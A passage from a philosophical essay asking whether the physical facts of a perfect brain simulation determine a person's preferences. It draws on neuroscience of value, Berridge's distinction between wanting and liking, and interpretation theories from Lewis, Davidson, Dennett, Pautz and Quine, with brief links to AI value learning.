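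Its example is that people and monkeys who see two options one after the other tend to favour the second. They may value an option more when it comes second, or they may value it the same and make a mistake when comparing the two. The choices are identical in either case, but if they value it more, the cells that respond to an offered juice should respond differently when that juice comes second. Shi found that these cells' responses did not account for the bias, which was instead related to activity during the comparison. So the bias seems to have come from errors in comparing the juices rather than from valuing the second one more, a distinction that nobody can draw from a policy.

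An investigator could try the same thing with Ana. Perhaps she watches the next episode on most nights because it starts by itself and she is too late or too careless in comparing it with going to bed. If her value cells showed a higher value for sleep even as she stayed on the sofa, that would be some evidence that staying up was a mistake.

The method is like a thermometer, which people first checked against what felt hot and cold, and later trusted over the feeling when the two disagreed. That trust was justified because its readings also predict when ice melts and how gases expand. Value cells have some independent support of this kind, from response times and stimulation, but most of it still concerns choices. Someone who thinks Ana's preference is what she stands by in the morning would need a reason to trust a measure that researchers checked against what thirsty monkeys choose.

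### Reading preferences when nobody is choosing

If preferences are states in the brain, it should be possible to detect them when a person isn't making a choice. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) recorded how people's brains responded to things they might later be offered, while they weren't deciding anything. The researchers built statistical models relating these responses to choices, then used them to predict choices that the models had not been fitted to, including choices about new items and choices by new groups of people. They concluded only that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

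The result counts against the idea that preferences form only when someone has to choose, since something related to the later choice was already there. It doesn't help much with Ana, though. The models learned which brain responses go with choosing something, so they would presumably predict that she chooses the episode on most nights, which someone with a perfect simulation can predict anyway.

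*Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* reports more detailed recordings, from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients who repeatedly stated how much various snacks were worth to them in an auction. Activity followed these values in many parts of the brain, including the orbitofrontal cortex. At other orbitofrontal sites, it also depended on how much the patient had valued the snacks offered earlier. A realist looking for a single place where the brain keeps a person's preferences therefore has too many candidates.

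### The case against stored values

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not use economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex or anywhere else. They meant values on a single numerical scale that lets a person compare any two things, such as an apple and an evening out. They did not deny that the activity of many brain cells varies with the values that researchers calculate from choices. But these values summarise behaviour, and they correlate with many other things, such as how much attention an animal pays to an option. Economists can describe a person *as if* she had a number for each option without claiming that the numbers are in her brain.

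They also pointed out that people often choose by simple rules that need no such numbers. Someone buying a train ticket might take the cheapest and look at the arrival time only to break a tie. And an animal can learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. To see how, take an animal that chooses between two levers, A and B, and has a single number $h$ that sets its tendency to choose A:

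$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h}}$$

Each time it chooses A, it adjusts $h$ by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,\bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the reward it got, $\bar r$ is its average reward so far, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it learns. (A similar rule lowers $h$ after a good reward from B.) If $h$ starts at 0, the animal chooses A half the time. Suppose it gets a reward of 3 from A when the average is 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Then $h$ rises to 0.2 and the probability of choosing A rises to about 55 per cent. A cell that carried $h$ would look very much like a value cell, but $h$ is only a tendency to press one lever more than the other. It contains no estimate of what either lever is worth. Confusingly, Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning calls such numbers "preferences".

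Defenders of value cells can reply that this doesn't fit what happens when the options change. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, offered monkeys three juices, two at a time. The cells for juice B responded to it in the same way whether the other juice was A or C. We would expect this if the cells represented a value for B, but not if they represented a tendency learned for one pair. Such a value signal would also help explain why an animal that prefers A to B and B to C usually prefers A to C. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the alternative explanation, though a more elaborate learner could have a separate tendency for each juice.

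Because of range adaptation, however, the best offer of A and the best offer of B can produce the same firing rate even if the monkey much prefers one to the other. The rates are on a common scale only after some other part of the brain corrects for the two ranges.

Experiments that switch off the area have given conflicting results. If animals needed it to compare values, they should choose badly without it. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part of the area in rats and saw no effect on their choices. They had earlier found the same with the outer part. The inactivation did work, because the same rats did worse at another task known to depend on that region. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off the corresponding area in mice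 and found that relative values changed erratically and choices became less consistent. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed part of the area for economic decisions, along with a deeper brain region that it connects to. The three groups used different tasks and targeted somewhat different regions, so it is hard to say which result is the exception.

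Research on the circuit has continued regardless. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* models choice with the same three groups of cells that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad described. It takes the stimulation experiments to have established the link to behaviour, but acknowledges that the division of labour with neighbouring areas is still under investigation.

Even if Hayden and Niv are right, realism about preferences could still be true, because a ranking doesn't need a common numerical scale. Their argument also barely affects Schroeder's theory, because the learner above still needs a reward $r$. It would mainly be a problem for a realist who expected to find a number for sleep and a number for the episode and check which was larger.

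### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that reward involves at least two processes that people usually treat as one. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting something, and "wanting" is the pull towards it. He puts both words in quotation marks because he means brain processes that can occur without any conscious feeling. He measures "liking" in rats by their facial expressions. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does.

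Removing a rat's dopamine separates the two processes. In a 1998 paper, Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that use it for reward. Rats in this condition stop eating, and starve unless someone feeds them through a tube. But when sugar solution touched their tongues, they licked their lips just as healthy rats did. Such a rat prefers sugar to nothing if its preference is what it enjoys, but not if its preference is what it pursues. Recordings from every cell in its brain would be consistent with both answers.

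An animal can also want something that it has only ever disliked. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes rats that had always disliked a very salty taste but began to want it when they were short of salt, even before they had tasted it in that state and learned that they now enjoyed it. A search of such a rat's brain for a stored record of salt's value would have found only bad experiences. The brain had worked out a new value from the rat's current needs.

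Ana may be in a similar position by her third episode. It ends on a cliff-hanger, the next episode is about to start, and she feels a strong pull to let it run. Suppose the copy shows that her wanting peaks at this point, but that she gets very little pleasure from the next episode and would get a good deal from lying down. She wants the episode more than sleep, even though she would like the sleep more. Her explicit plan to be in bed by now is a third state, since Berridge also distinguishes this kind of deliberate wanting from the pull of a cue.

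### Which signal is the preference?

A realist could say that science will settle what preferences are, as it settled what water is. People used the word "water" for centuries before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and nobody had to adopt a rule to decide this. Schroeder treats desire in roughly this way. He starts with the typical signs that someone wants something and looks for the state that underlies them, which he thinks is the one that drives reward learning.

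This works if one state underlies all the signs. It worked less well for jade, which turned out to be two different minerals that look alike. Chemists could tell the minerals apart, but chemistry alone did not determine whether both should count as jade. Berridge's results suggest that preference is more like jade than like water. People usually pursue what they enjoy and learn to repeat it, so it usually makes no difference which of these processes we call preference. When the processes diverge, neuroscience can explain exactly how Ana wants one thing and likes another, but it does not establish whether the wanting or the liking determines that she prefers sleep.

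Researchers who have to choose between these signals tend to pick the one that suits their purpose. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that "subjective value" in economics refers to what a person chooses, not to how pleasant they find it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to predict what people will buy. Sotala, who wants machines to learn human values, mainly goes by liking, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture based on intuition. An economist and Sotala could agree on every fact about the copy of Ana's brain and still disagree about what she prefers. So the choice of signal looks like an added assumption, at least when the signals conflict.

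Still, this is a much smaller assumption than a free choice of labels would be. Sotala mentions a test in which young children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they will get the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five. Their behaviour suggests that they prefer fewer treats, but wanting, liking and reward would all presumably favour more. In a case like this, an investigator who knew the mechanism could correct the preference inferred from behaviour without deciding which of the signals is the real preference.

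De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as a number that represents how they would judge the outcome if they encountered it, even if they have never thought about it. This definition doesn't depend on picking one signal. He takes values to be psychological facts, and says that readers can substitute "preference" or "desire" for "value".

He distinguishes this from reward, which is the more basic sense that an experience is good or bad. The value of an outcome $o$ is its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus the difference it is expected to make to other things the person cares about:

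$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Suppose Ana gives going to bed early a value of 1 for its own sake and watching the episode a value of 4. She also gives being alert the next day a value of 10 and being tired a value of 0. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of being alert if she goes to bed early and a 40 per cent chance if she watches the episode. Going to bed early then has an impact of $9 - 4 = 5$ and a total value of $1 + 5 = 6$. Watching has an impact of $4 - 9 = -5$ and a total value of $4 - 5 = -1$. An investigator who looked for what Ana finds rewarding in itself would conclude that she prefers the episode, but on de Font-Reaulx's definition she prefers going to bed early.

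De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that people compute expected values like these, which is roughly what Hayden and Niv dispute. But his definition needs only facts about how Ana would judge, however her brain reaches the judgment. A perfect simulation is an excellent source of such facts, since the investigator can present the copy with any outcome and observe its judgment.

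He would still have to know which of the copy's responses is a judgment, and whether to count Ana's verdict on the sofa or the one she gives the next morning. De Font-Reaulx raises a related problem about someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it barely affects their health. He asks whether a machine should help them smoke or go by what they would want if they knew the truth, and leaves the question open.

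## Preferences as the best interpretation of a person

A search of Ana's brain turns up several states that could each count as her preference. Interpretivists think her preference is whatever the best account of her as a whole person assigns to her, so they don't try to pick one of these states. But they have to explain what makes one account better than another.

Lewis tried to do this in his paper on Karl. He started with P, the whole physical truth about Karl, and tried to solve for three unknowns: Karl's beliefs and desires expressed in our language, the same beliefs and desires expressed in Karl's language, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could discover them, so it doesn't matter how efficiently the mighty knower in his story works. The knower could go through every possible assignment of beliefs, desires and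 meanings, one at a time, and keep those that satisfy the rules.

Armstrong and Mindermann searched through planner-reward pairs in much the same way, but they required only that a pair reproduce the policy. Lewis adds rules from what he calls our general theory of persons, the common-sense platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. He thinks these platitudes partly define words such as "desire", so nothing counts as Karl's desires unless it more or less fits them. The theory also includes the factual claim that almost every human being has something that fits. Karl could be an exception, in which case he would have no desires at all.

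Lewis keeps scientific discoveries out of the definition of desire because everyone shares the concept. Facts about dopamine might help an investigator find out what Ana wants. But if a theory made dopamine part of what wanting is, Lewis would say it was "changing the subject". Schroeder would reply that scientists often discover the nature of something we already talk about, as chemists did with water, and that desire can be studied the same way.

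### Karl at the bus stop

Lewis lists six rules and says he may have missed some. The *Rationalization Principle* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour, by which Lewis means bare bodily movement. P includes the path Karl's fingers took across a piece of paper, but not the fact that he was signing a cheque, which is a matter of interpretation. Lewis makes the rule exact with decision theory, which he regards as a tidier form of common sense. What Karl did at a given moment should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it, among everything he could have done then, according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him.

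Suppose Karl is standing in the rain at a bus stop, and his arm goes up as a bus approaches. The obvious interpretation is that he wants to ride home and thinks that buses stop for raised arms. Say that riding home is worth 10 to him and walking home in the rain is worth 0. He thinks the bus has a 95 per cent chance of stopping if he raises his arm and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. His expected utilities are then

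$$\text{arm up: } 0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \qquad \text{arm down: } 0.2 \times 10 = 2$$

and raising his arm is the right thing to do. But perhaps Karl wants to walk home in the rain, which is worth 10 to him, while riding is worth 0. He thinks the bus has a 95 per cent chance of driving past if he raises his arm and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. The two sums come out exactly the same, so the Rationalization Principle is equally happy with both stories.

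Lewis's *Principle of Charity* separates them. In its crude form, it tells us to ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires that he ought to have, which in practice means the ones we have. Lewis prefers a version that makes allowances for Karl's different life. There should be one method of learning from evidence, $I$, that would lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and to Karl's beliefs from his. And there should be one set of basic values, $V$, that would lead roughly to our desires from our beliefs and to Karl's desires from his:

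$$I(E_{\text{ours}}) \approx B_{\text{ours}} \qquad I(E_{\text{Karl}}) \approx B_{\text{Karl}}$$

$$V(B_{\text{ours}}) \approx D_{\text{ours}} \qquad V(B_{\text{Karl}}) \approx D_{\text{Karl}}$$

Karl's evidence is in P, which includes all the light that has ever reached his eyes. If he has watched hundreds of buses stop for raised arms, any method of learning that leads us to expect the next bus to stop would lead him to expect it too, so the second story gives him a belief he has no reason to hold. His supposed wish to get soaked is a smaller problem. Lewis writes "approximately" because upbringing changes people's values (some learn to like raw eel), and some people enjoy walking in the rain. But if Karl did, and had ordinary beliefs about buses, he would have kept his arm down.

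Together these two rules deal with the reversal that defeated the simplicity argument. Lewis lets us choose the zero and the unit of desire as we like, so we can replace a utility $u$ with

$$u' = au + b \qquad (a > 0)$$

without changing anything about Karl. If $a$ is negative, though, the option with the highest expected utility becomes the one with the lowest. Once Karl's evidence has fixed his beliefs, the Rationalization Principle rules out the negative sign. The pair in which Ana wants the opposite of everything she does fails for this reason. Armstrong could ask why people should have to maximise what they want instead of minimising it. Lewis's answer would be that a state that regularly led people away from something wouldn't be a desire for it.

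Ana's choices between cake and salad are harder to interpret. Whether she always wants salad or always wants cake, she sometimes fails to choose it, so both interpretations conflict with the Rationalization Principle in the same way. Charity supports the salad interpretation if we would want salad in her place. Lewis also allows desires to change over time, so a third interpretation is that Ana's tastes change with her tiredness and she chooses what she wants at every meal. The best interpretation depends on how much weight each rule should get.

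### What Karl says

The other four rules concern language. Suppose Karl shouts "Usbay!" when a bus comes round the corner. According to the *Principle of Truthfulness*, we should translate his words so that he and the people he talks to are trying to speak truly and expect the same of one another. If "Usbay!" means that a bus is present, Karl should want to avoid shouting it when there is no bus, and should tend to believe there is one when he hears somebody else shout it. According to *Generativity*, a finite and fairly uniform set of rules should cover the whole language, so "usbay" shouldn't mean a bus one day and something else the next. The *Triangle Principle* requires Karl's attitudes to match whether we express them in his language or ours. If one of his sentences means that he will ride home, he should want that sentence to be true exactly as much as he wants to ride home.

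Under the last rule, the *Manifestation Principle*, what Karl can be brought to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has some reason to deceive. Lewis thinks there should be a matching rule for desires, but he doesn't quite see how to state it. So when Ana says in the morning that she would rather have slept, we can conclude that she *believes* she would rather have slept, but the principle doesn't settle how much this belief should count against what she did on the sofa.

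Lewis's favoured procedure is to start by working out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and his evidence, using Charity and the Rationalization Principle. At this stage he would treat Karl's speech as one more kind of behaviour to explain, and he would translate Karl's language only afterwards. He contrasts this with a method he builds from Donald Davidson's work, which starts with a rough guess at Karl's attitudes, based on Charity, and then uses what Karl is disposed to say to work out what he believes. Lewis thought that method put too much emphasis on belief as people express it in words, and too little on belief as shown in the rest of their behaviour.

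### Davidson's artificial man

Davidson considered something very close to a perfect simulation in *The Material Mind* (1973). He imagined an artificial man, physically just like one of us, whose makers understand everything inside him in terms of physics and can explain and predict each of his movements. Davidson argued that to learn what he thinks or means, they would still have to interpret him as they would anyone else. He granted that they could take the man apart instead of staging experiments on him, but that would only tell them what he would do in circumstances they had fully specified.

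This follows from Davidson's view that no strict laws connect brain states to attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* sets out the kind of law he had in mind. If $M$ is a mental state and $N$ a physical one, the law would be

$$\forall x\,(x \text{ is in } M \leftrightarrow x \text{ is in } N)$$

With a list of such laws, an investigator could translate a scan of Ana's brain straight into a list of her desires.

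Davidson denies that strict laws link brain states to attitudes, because we ascribe attitudes under a demand that doesn't exist in physics. When we decide what someone wants, we fit the answer to everything else we take them to believe, want and mean, so that they make reasonable sense as a whole. Suppose that everyone who has ever wanted to sleep was in state $N$ at the time, and nobody else was. One evening Ana is in $N$, but she has a night shift ahead. She has just drunk two coffees, is annoyed at feeling drowsy, and sets off for work early. Most of us would say that she wants to stay awake and that the supposed law has an exception. Physicists have no comparable reason to revise the charge they assign to a particle.

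In *Mental Events*, Davidson uses the lack of strict laws in mental terms to argue that desires are not separate from the brain. He starts from the principle that mental and physical events cause one another. If Ana notices a ship approaching, for instance, the ship's approach has caused her to believe that it is coming. He adds that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two. No strict law uses mental terms, so the law covering Ana's noticing must describe it in physical terms, and her noticing must therefore be a physical event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Anomalous Monism*, named after this position, summarises the result as a psychology that shares the objects of physics but does not reduce to it.

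If Ana's preferences supervene on the physical facts, then anyone exactly like her, in exactly the same surroundings, wants what she wants. This link has no exceptions, but it covers only her duplicates, and we can't use it to learn what they want until someone has interpreted one of them. Lewis was more hopeful than Davidson. He thought we could state the facts about Karl's desires in the language of physics, if we took that language fairly broadly.

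Davidson's argument is also compatible with the neuroscience of value, because he denies only that the links between mind and brain are strict. Cells that reliably track how much a monkey wants a juice are good evidence of what it wants, but on his view that evidence can never outweigh everything else we know about the monkey.

### The pattern the Martians miss

The artificial man's makers can already predict everything he does. If nobody can translate his brain states into desires one by one, you might wonder why his makers should bother with desires at all.

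Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, you work from what it is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, you assume it will do what it was built to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and you predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. He starts by assuming that people want survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Ana's bed presumably counts as comfort and her series as entertainment. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of something's behaviour, that thing really does have beliefs and desires.

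Dennett doesn't count a lectern as having beliefs and desires, even though it behaves just as it should if it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. That interpretation adds nothing, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up a desire to match. Interpreting Ana as wanting whatever she does has the same defect. The reward function comes from a list of her actions, so nobody could use it to predict an action that wasn't on the list.

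Robert Nozick suggested a harder case, in which Martians understand us as well as clever engineers understand thermostats. They know the position of every particle on Wall Street and can work out the closing price days in advance, without ever thinking of the bodies they track as brokers who want things. If they don't need to think of us as having beliefs and desires, perhaps these exist only for observers with limited minds. Someone with a perfect simulation of Ana could likewise predict her without interpreting her, so any interpretation of her may be like the interpretation of the lectern.

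Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They might predict every finger movement a broker makes on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements of his fingers or vocal cords, and the market would have reacted in the same way. These movements are all ways of ordering 500 shares, but nobody who thinks only about particles would group them together. Similarly, whether Ana starts the next episode with her thumb, her elbow or a word to the television, she will still be on the sofa at half past twelve.

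He also imagines a Martian and a human in a prediction contest. They both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and telling him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating many details, including exactly how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic. The human relied on a pattern that the Martian has never noticed, and that would hold under most changes to the traffic.

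In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that data contain a real pattern if there is a way to describe them that takes less space than listing every bit, whether or not anyone has found it. The Gardners' evening easily meets this test, since a few words about a dinner stand in for an enormous number of particles. This is a good answer to the Martians but a weaker one to Armstrong, because reversing both what the Gardners want and how they pursue it gives a description that is almost exactly as short.

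A further point of Dennett's about rich systems helps explain how anyone would know that a given pattern of input to a simulation stands for a bedroom. A bare thermostat could equally control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about temperature. It could be given an eye that spots people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, there are fewer places where the device would still work. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is left in practice, although Dennett says that others always remain logically possible. Ana's brain is vastly richer, and it is hard to imagine that anything but a world with beds would suit it as well.

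### Whether an interpretation can be a fact

Armstrong took the word "stance" from Dennett, and *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* quotes Dennett's description of how the intentional stance works. They agree that saying what someone prefers means interpreting them. Armstrong infers that what someone prefers isn't a fact about the world. Dennett rejects that inference. He says that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is perfectly objective.

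Armstrong replies that the two stances have different purposes. People take the intentional stance to predict behaviour, and its predictions can turn out right or wrong. They take what he calls the preference stance to find out what someone wants so that they can provide it, and his theorem with Mindermann shows that predicting someone well doesn't guarantee finding out what they want. He accepts that we predict people better when we credit them with familiar wants and biases, but he attributes this to our evolved empathy, which makes it easy for us to model other people as being like ourselves. In the same way, "Thor is angry" was once an easy explanation of lightning, although it is far more complicated than electromagnetism for anyone who has to build Thor from scratch.

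This is a strong reply to Dennett as long as the success of the stance means only successful prediction. Lewis is better placed to answer it, since his rules don't ask which interpretation predicts best. They ask which one makes Karl most reasonable in the light of his evidence and his circumstances, and P settles a good deal of that whatever anyone's purposes are. The interpretivist answer to the question about the simulation is then:

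A person's preferences follow from the physical facts about them together with the rules of interpretation, and those rules are part of the concept of a person.

A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts suggested that preferences might be a function that only onlookers compute from the brain's features. Lewis could agree and add that the meaning of "prefers" determines which function.

So Lewis would reject Armstrong's claim that a machine would not be wrong to interpret humans as fully rational. On Lewis's view, the machine is either wrong about what people prefer or using the word "prefer" to mean something else. Its interpretation could be consistent and still be wrong, just as someone who consistently counts his cousins as sisters gets the number of his sisters wrong.

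Armstrong could object that our concept of a preference is a product of our evolved empathy, and that creatures with other instincts would have other rules for assigning preferences. An interpretivist can accept this without making the facts about preferences depend on us, by adapting a view about morality that Byrne considers. On that view, something is morally good if an ideal impartial observer would judge it to be good. If the observer is an idealised version of human beings as they actually are, the moral facts would have been the same even if our moral judgments had been different. Similarly, if we had evolved without empathy, we would have had no concept of a preference, or a different one, but Ana would still have had the preferences that our actual rules assign to her.

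The disagreement makes less practical difference than it seems to. Armstrong told a commenter that it doesn't bother him much if preferences are subjective, because people can use their own empathy and self-reflection to define them well enough. He and Lewis would both expect a machine without the rules to go astray, and both would want someone to give it the rules, but they differ over whether the machine would have made a mistake. Lewis's answer also depends on our concept containing enough rules to decide the cases people care about, and his six rules don't obviously decide Ana's.

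### The interpreter's own mind

Explaining minds in terms of interpretation is somewhat odd, since an interpreter already has a mind. Byrne makes this point about the version he finds in Dennett and Davidson, which relies on the judgments of an ideal interpreter. To ascribe a belief to Ana is to believe something about her, so the account presupposes facts about what interpreters believe. Byrne concludes that interpretivism, in his sense, can't be a theory of what facts about minds consist in, though he doesn't treat this as a refutation. At most, it can be the claim that those facts always match the judgments of an ideal interpreter.

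For that reason, Byrne says that Lewis certainly doesn't fit his definition of an interpretivist. Lewis's account works even if nobody interprets Karl. We could remove the mighty knower and still ask which assignment of desires best satisfies the rules, much as we can ask which move is best in a chess position when nobody is playing.

A related worry is that Lewis's rules are themselves sentences that need interpreting, so perhaps someone could satisfy the letter of them by giving a strange meaning to "reasonable" or "evidence". Hilary Putnam raised a general form of this objection against theories of how words get their meaning. He argued that any constraint a philosopher proposes is just more theory, which one can always reinterpret until it comes out true. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, sets out Lewis's reply and finds it wholly persuasive, although he doubts other parts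 of Lewis's account. Lewis said that a correct interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make the philosopher's statement of it come out true. Similarly, an engineer can't make a bridge safer by redefining "tonne", because the bridge still has to bear the weight of the traffic.

The interpreter's own mind is an advantage for someone who actually has a copy of Ana's brain. Byrne uses the name "Homely Interpreter" for an interpreter who never makes mistakes but relies on the everyday methods we all use. He thinks she would be lost if she had only a physical description. Similarly, someone who is told where every patch of colour lies on a canvas can't tell whether the painting is beautiful without seeing it or a duplicate. A physical duplicate of a person in duplicate surroundings would also serve the Homely Interpreter as well as the original. So a simulation with a face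 and a voice could be far more useful to an ordinary interpreter than a table with exactly the same information, because she could watch the copy yawn during a film and ask it what is wrong.

Her methods still have limits. Byrne imagines a believer with astonishing senses who has overwhelming evidence that nobody is watching him. Anyone who came to interpret him would destroy the belief she was trying to discover. A simulation makes this easier, since she can watch the copy from outside its world. Byrne also points out that she has to understand her subject's language, and that someone relying on everyday methods might never learn Chinese, however long she stayed in China.

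Lewis's account still depends partly on interpreters' minds, because his Principle of Charity refers to what *we* desire. He saw the objection that this is only our opinion, and asked whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair answer for one person interpreting another, but it is less helpful for explaining where desires come from. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, argues that Lewis's account is circular, because he uses facts about what is valuable to decide what Karl desires, and elsewhere explains what is valuable in terms of what Karl and his community would desire to desire. A machine meant to learn human values by being charitable would face a practical version of the same problem, since it would need much of what it was trying to learn before it could start.

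### Whether experience has to come first

Pautz keeps Lewis's idea that the right interpretation is the one that makes Karl most reasonable, but thinks it should start from Karl's experiences. In his example, a rock is flying towards Karl, and Karl steps aside. According to one perverse interpretation, Karl believes that the rock is moving away, wants it to hit him on the head, and thinks that stepping aside will magically bring it back. This explains his behaviour perfectly, but Pautz says it is wrong because Karl vividly experiences a rock coming towards him, which gives him a reason to believe that one is coming. Experience can also give him reasons to want things. If he is in severe pain, he has a basic reason to want it to stop.

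For the account to work, the facts about what Karl experiences and which of his movements are actions have to be settled before the facts about what he believes and wants. An interpreter needs to find reasons only for Karl's actions, not his twitches, but if we define actions as movements that desires cause, the account is circular again. Pautz suggests that Karl's actions are the movements he experiences himself as making happen. Pautz also takes facts about what is reasonable as given, without trying to explain them in physical terms, and says the theory is "up to its ears in normativity".

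Pautz also uses experience to argue against Fodor's picture of desires as sentences stored in the brain. He imagines Karl, a starving hominid without language who has just discovered vanilla ice cream. While Karl is eating it, the symbols in his brain get scrambled for ten seconds. The sentence in his desire box now means that he will have something bitter and disgusting in his mouth, but his experience and behaviour don't change. On Fodor's theory, Karl briefly has a crazy desire for disgusting food. Pautz thinks Karl obviously still wants the nice ice cream. If that is right, an investigator who read only the stored sentences could get Karl's desires wrong even with a flawless translation. Fodor might answer that the symbols haven't changed their meaning if they still make Karl eat and enjoy ice cream, but his theory lets symbols keep their old meaning when their usual connections fail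 for a while.

Pautz doesn't think that Karl's physical relations to his surroundings can determine what he experiences. On a planet he calls black-and-white earth, every black object has a red object sealed inside it, and the two colours always change together. When Karl looks at a black object, his visual system responds to something that correlates equally well with the black surface and the red core. The physical facts about what his brain tracks don't seem to favour either colour, yet it can't be indeterminate whether his experience is blackish or reddish. Pautz concludes that experience involves a special relation of awareness that depends on Karl's brain but can't be reduced to physical relations. He claims that a robot that worked just as Karl does but had no experience would have many equally good interpretations.

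The claim about the robot seems too strong for preferences. Black-and-white earth shows at most that it could be unclear which of two colours the robot is responding to. A robot that ducks whenever a rock comes near is still just as plausibly trying not to be hit, and Dennett would say that this is the interpretation that works. Pautz is more convincing about cases where what someone wants depends on how things feel to them. Suppose Ana barely enjoys her third episode and feels dreadful the next day. Both experiences give her reasons, and an interpreter who knew about them might well ascribe to her a stronger desire for sleep than one who knew only when she pressed play.

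If Pautz is right, what a perfect simulation can show depends on how experience relates to the brain, and he takes no side on that. If brain states necessitate experiences, the physical facts fix Ana's preferences, but someone with only those facts would still need to know which brain states go with which experiences to work out what she prefers. If brains and experiences are instead connected by laws that could have been different, a physical duplicate of Ana under other laws might feel nothing, and the physical facts alone wouldn't fix her preferences.

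## How much the rules of interpretation leave undecided

Lewis hoped that a single interpretation of Karl would satisfy his rules better than any other. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought the corresponding hope for language was mistaken, however many physical facts the interpreter knows. He imagined a translator in the jungle whose host says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She writes "rabbit". Another translator writes "undetached rabbit-part", and everything he sees afterwards supports his translation too, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit-parts. To test this, he could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words he takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

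The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, including physics, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that translation has a further problem that physics doesn't. Two translators can accept the same complete theory of the world, agreeing about every table and neuron, and still attribute different beliefs to the speaker. Quine concluded that translation remains undecided even given "the whole truth about nature", and that there is no fact about which translation is right.

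The whole truth about nature would include everything in a perfect simulation. But Quine thought that only people's observable behaviour, including what they would say in other circumstances, could determine what their words mean. A realist such as Fodor thinks meaning also depends on what causes the symbols in a person's head, and can reply that Quine ignored the most important evidence.

Several philosophers have raised an objection much like the one the commenter made in 2022. They object that if no fact determines what a speaker's words mean, then she doesn't know what she means herself, which is hard to believe. A little indeterminacy about preferences is easier to accept, since people are often unsure which of two things they would rather have, and sometimes there may be no fact about which they prefer.

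### When rival interpretations are harmless

Davidson agreed that interpretation is indeterminate but suggested that this matters no more than the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. A room at 20°C is also at 68°F, and someone who can read both scales has the same reasons to turn the heating up or leave it alone whichever scale they use.

One way to test his suggestion for preferences is to give two helpers rival interpretations and ask whether they would ever act differently. With Quine's rival translations they would not, because anyone who hands the host a live rabbit when he asks for a gavagai also hands him undetached rabbit parts. Changing the zero or the unit of a reward function usually makes no difference to what a helper does either, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic. But it can matter if a helper has to weigh Ana's sleep against her neighbour's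 party, because doubling all the numbers in Ana's reward function could change whose side he takes.

The two opposite readings of Ana's meals fail the test, because a helper who follows one serves salad and a helper who follows the other serves cake. Yet changing the sign of both the reward function and the planner converts one reading into the other, just as a simple rule converts temperatures between scales. So a conversion rule isn't enough to make the difference harmless. It would be enough if helpers used both together, as people do when they predict what Ana will eat, but a helper who wants to give Ana what she prefers uses only the reward function.

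### Trading belief against desire

The opposite readings of Ana's meals attribute different degrees of rationality to her. Interpretations can also conflict when they all treat her as perfectly rational, because a difference in the beliefs they attribute to her can offset a difference in what they say she wants.

Suppose Ana takes an umbrella to work. She may think rain is quite likely and moderately dislike getting wet, or she may think rain is unlikely but hate getting wet. For each interpretation, the table gives the probability she assigns to rain and how much she values each outcome.

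| | Chance of rain | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
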